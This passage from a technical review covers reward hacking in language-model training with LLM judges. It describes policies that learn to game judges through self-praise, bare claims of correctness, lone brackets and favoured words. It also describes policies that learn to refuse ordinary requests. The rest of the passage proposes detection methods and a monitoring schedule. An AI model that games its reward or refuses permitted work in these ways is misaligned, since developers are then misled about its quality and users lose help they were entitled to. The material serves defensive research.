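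variance of the average = (v + τ²/k) / n, and cost = n × (G + k × J)

For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

k = √(τ² × G / (v × J))

In the earlier estimate, one judge call needed 27% as much computation as the rollout, so G/J is about 3.7. If the judge's random error has as much variance as everything else combined, the best number of calls is about two. If it has a quarter of that variance, the best number is one. Four or more calls make sense only if the judge is very noisy or each call takes very little computation. The model doesn't account for GRPO's scaling or the time training GPUs spend waiting.

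A stronger judge can reduce the bias itself. At the prices above, one GPT-5-mini call costs nearly as much as eight calls to the 9B model. But a better judge doesn't always cost much more, since the one that held up better in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, gpt-oss-120b, is an open model that can run on a single GPU. A panel of different models can also reduce bias, but only to the extent that its members make different errors.

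Periodic checks with held-out judges are much cheaper. Having three of them grade 500 answers every 25 steps takes 30,000 calls over 500 steps, about half a percent of the 6.1 million calls required with two orders, three judges and four samples. Even if each call cost ten times as much as a GPT-5-mini call, the checks would cost about $230, only slightly more than grading every rollout once with GPT-5-mini. The checks can show when to stop training or replace the judge, but they don't improve the reward.

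The studies with measurements don't show which use of extra compute is best, because the competing methods didn't have equal compute budgets. Wang and colleagues trained for 200 steps both with and without their judge. The judge raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's score from 29.9% to 31.4%, but the run with the judge also used 23.3 more GPU-hours. Wan and colleagues also used the same training set-up for each reward, although the amount of compute used for judging varied.

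An equal-cost test could give each run about $200 for judging. One run would use a single GPT-5-mini call per rollout, and another would average the scores from seven calls to the 9B judge. A third would call the 9B judge once per rollout and spend the remaining $170 or so on held-out checks to pick the best checkpoint. The test would then have to compare the final policies using human graders or an answer key, since any of the judges could favour the policy trained on its own scores.

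## How can a failing reward be noticed during training?

Periodic checks take few resources, but they help only if they measure something other than the training reward, because that reward can keep rising even when the answers don't improve. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training reward peaked at the last checkpoint or within 25 steps of it. But with the weak judge, the reward based on the held-out judges' verdicts had stopped rising by about step 250, roughly 200 steps before training ended.

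### Comparing the policy with itself

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge at all, the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't. At each checkpoint, the developer does the following:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer with the rubric in the prompt.
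3. Remove the rubric and compute the same average for the same text.
4. Subtract the average in step 2 from the one in step 3, and take the mean over all 3,000 answers.

The result is normally negative because the policy was given the rubric when it wrote the answers. Suppose an answer averages −0.6 per token with the rubric and −1.0 without it, for a result of −0.4. If the figures at a later checkpoint are −0.6 and −0.85, the result has risen to −0.25, so the policy has become more likely to write such answers without the rubric.

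The gap between the policy's scores with and without the rubric is informative because the policy already writes answers that satisfy the rubric when it can read it. On the medical prompts, the held-out judges gave the untrained model's answers 0.75 when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. The score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the weak-judge run, so it was a fairly steady target. If the training reward rises while the gap stops shrinking, the policy is probably gaining reward in some way other than by meeting the criteria.

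Within each run, the correlation between the gap and the held-out judges' reward was 0.91 to 0.97. Any two measures that improve early in training will correlate, so the timing of the peaks is a stricter test. In the four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the held-out judges' reward. The table shows the medical runs with the weak judge for three policy sizes.

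| Policy | Gap closest to zero | Held-out reward highest | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 250 | 250 | 475 |
| 14B | 200 | 200 | 450 |
| 32B | 325 | 400 | 400 |

The exact match for the 7B policy is partly luck, because its held-out reward was 0.379 at both step 250 and step 350. Stopping where the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13 points of held-out reward out of 100, while stopping where the training reward was highest would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. Longer answers don't explain the pattern, because answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stalled.

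All of these policies came from the Qwen2.5 family, and each setting had one run. The gap also doesn't measure anything the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, yet judges not shown the rubric usually preferred the untrained model.

### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues planted known preferences in a judge and used the resulting training runs to test a Reward Hacking Detection Agent, a language model with tools for reading the training log and running its own analyses. For each logged answer, the agent gets the training step, the prompt, the answer, the rubric and the total score, but not the part of the score that came from the planted preference. It typically compares early and late answers, identifies a possible reward hack, counts how often it occurs, and narrows down when it began to spread.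 It then reports a starting step with supporting evidence.

The researchers could check that step because they controlled the planted bonus. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus per answer and the share of top-scoring answers with the favoured feature both crossed their thresholds. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds, took the most common result as the reference step, and reported the full range.

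The table compares the agent with two baselines that used the same model, Qwen3.5-plus. One was Claude Code, a general coding agent. The other was a fixed monitor that had no tools or memory and read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Planted preference | Reference step (range) | Detection agent | Claude Code | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instruction following | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
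| Certain words, instruction following | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Format, instruction following | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Certain words, medical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | No alert |
| Tone, medical | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | No alert |
| Self-praise, medical | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | No alert |

The agent's errors add up to 120 steps. Claude Code's add up to 198 with the same model and 269 to 420 with three Claude models. The agent's lead over the same-model baseline comes from the second run in the table. Across the other five runs, the agent's errors total 104 steps and the baseline's 94, although more of the agent's estimates fall within the reference range. Giving the fixed monitor the training scores didn't improve it.

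At about $0.05 per run, the agent is cheap enough to use routinely, but the test was easier than live monitoring would be because the agent read complete logs. It could use late answers, where the trick was obvious, to find earlier answers that used the same trick. Wang and colleagues also didn't test it on the two runs in which no hacking developed, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

The agent's explanations of failures were less reliable than its dates for them. In the medical run where the judge favoured closings such as "feel free to ask", the agent cited that phrase as evidence but called the problem length inflation. A person should therefore read the evidence before changing the reward.

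All the planted preferences also left visible traces in the wording or layout. But the wrong answers that fooled the judges in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* contained ordinary mistakes, such as an incorrect sum. An agent that looks for repeated phrases would probably miss such mistakes.

### What other checks can miss

Whether a held-out judge's score rises or falls during training is more informative than how high it is. *Rubric Dropout* points out that a judge that is too strict by a constant amount lowers its whole curve, but can't make the curve fall while the training reward rises. The paper acknowledges that errors that change with the policy could make it fall.

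A held-out judge may not reveal a failing reward if it shares blind spots with the training judge, because both scores then rise together. This happened when a policy learned to refuse ordinary requests and the held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave the refusals high scores.

A benchmark graded by a language model can have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues trained a policy that learned to praise its own answers. It scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for a policy trained without the planted preference. But on IFBench, where a program checks whether answers follow the instructions, it scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for the other policy.

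Questions with known answers avoid shared blind spots, because a program can compare the final answer with the key. But they don't cover tasks without such answers, so a policy could keep solving mathematics problems while its medical advice gets worse.

People can grade answers on any task, but grading takes time. Wang and colleagues call dense human grading throughout training infeasible, and had two people grade answers from only 24 steps. People may be more useful for confirming a suspected trick. Five of the researchers received a definition of the trick and independently rated 120 answers as free of it, showing early signs of it, or dominated by it. At least four of the five agreed on 101 answers.

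An average refusal rate can also hide refusals concentrated in one kind of question. Suppose 2% of the test questions ask for capitals of former states, and the policy stops answering any of them. The overall refusal rate rises by only two percentage points, which a developer could mistake for sensible caution. The developer can catch this by taking questions that the policy answered correctly before training and tracking refusals separately for each kind.

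### Which tricks to watch for

Some failures can be predicted before training starts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiply how often the untrained policy writes a given trick by how often the judge accepts it, and call the product the trick's exposure. If a training step has 256 rollouts, 2% of them merely claim to be correct, and the judge accepts 60% of those claims, the trick earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 3.1 rewards per step. If another 0.5% of rollouts are just a lone bracket and the judge accepts 90% of them, that trick earns 1.2. The bare claim should therefore spread first, even though the judge accepts a higher share of the brackets.

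The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems against seven judges. In the 12 main runs where the policy exploited a trick, the first trick it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. That first trick was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs.

The untrained policy used these tricks only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it to produce them. Their results show which known trick training will favor once the policy uses it often enough, but not how likely an ordinary policy is to start using one. They also looked for only 14 kinds of trick, and a policy could find others.

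All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On such problems, a trick that the judge accepts is often the only rollout in its group that earns a reward. A developer should therefore sample the policy on prompts it usually fails.

One audit isn't enough, because the policy may take up another trick later. In three of four runs with two planted tricks, the trick that the judge accepted more often overtook the one that led at first, and did so before step 300. Lyu and colleagues tested the policy every ten steps during training on 100 problems, with two answers to each. They counted a trick as exploited if the share of answers that used it, were wrong and still fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

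### A schedule for one run

The schedule below combines ideas from these studies, but none of them tested it as a whole. It assumes the 500-step run from the cost estimates. One judge with a rubric provides the reward, and three other judges are held out.

| When | Check | Judge calls | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Submit 15 known tricks to the training judge on 200 prompts | 3,000 | 0 |
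| Before training | Sample 4,000 answers to hard prompts and count the tricks | 0 | 0 |
| Before training | Compare all four judges with people on 200 answers | 800 | 200 |
| Every 25 steps | Grade 300 answers with all four judges, using the rubric | 1,200 | 0 |
| Every 25 steps | Have the held-out judges compare 100 answers with the untrained model's, in both orders and without the rubric | 600 | 0 |
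| Every 25 steps | Check 200 answers against a key and against the training judge's verdict without the key | 200 | 0 |
| Every 25 steps | Count refusals on 500 questions, 50 of each of ten kinds | 0 | 0 |
| Every 25 steps | Compute the self-internalization gap from 3,000 new answers | 0 | 0 |
| Every 25 steps | Run the log-reading agent, and have a person read the 20 highest-scoring answers | 0 | 20 |
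| Before release | Have people compare 300 answers with the untrained model's, without knowing which is which | 0 | 300 |
| Before release | Test the calibration of the training judge on 200 new answers | 200 | 200 |
| Before release | Have a new judge compare 500 answers with the untrained model's, in both orders and without the rubric | 1,000 | 0 |
| Before release | Count refusals on 2,000 questions, 200 of each kind | 0 | 0 |

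The refusal counts assume that a program can recognize a refusal, and the agent's own model calls are not included. The developer should run the periodic checks once before training as a baseline, leaving out the comparison with the untrained model, which takes 1,400 calls.

Each later round takes 2,000 calls, or 40,000 over the run. The training judge makes 10,000 of these and the held-out judges make 30,000. Scoring every rollout once takes 256,000 calls, so the periodic checks add about 16% more calls, though the held-out judges will usually cost more per call. Mahmoud and colleagues imply in their main text that each criterion needs a separate call, which would multiply the cost of rubric grading, but their published prompt grades the whole rubric in one call. On their medical examples, grading each criterion separately changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points.

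These sample sizes are enough to find large problems. If 15% of top-scoring answers contain a trick, a person who reads 20 of them has a 96% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.85²⁰). Small declines are harder to detect. If the change in an answer's score between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, the margin of error for the average change over 300 prompts is about ±0.023. The held-out reward in Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge medical run fell by less than that, 0.019, between steps 250 and 450.

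It is therefore reasonable to pause training if the held-out score stays below its earlier best for three checks in a row while the training reward rises. A pause would also be reasonable if the answer-key check reaches Lyu and colleagues' threshold, a five-point rise in wrongly accepted answers at two consecutive checks. If refusals rise sharply on one kind of question, someone should read those answers, even if every average is improving.

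Some tricks can spread widely between checks made every 25 steps. In the medical run where the judge favoured certain words, the share of answers with the trick rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. Checking every ten steps on hard prompts with known answers would take little extra compute. The developer should save the policy at every check, so that training can resume from a version from before the problem began.

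The checks before release need new prompts and a new judge because the developer will probably have chosen the checkpoint with the best held-out score. Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints favours those that scored well by luck or because their answers exploit the held-out judges' errors.
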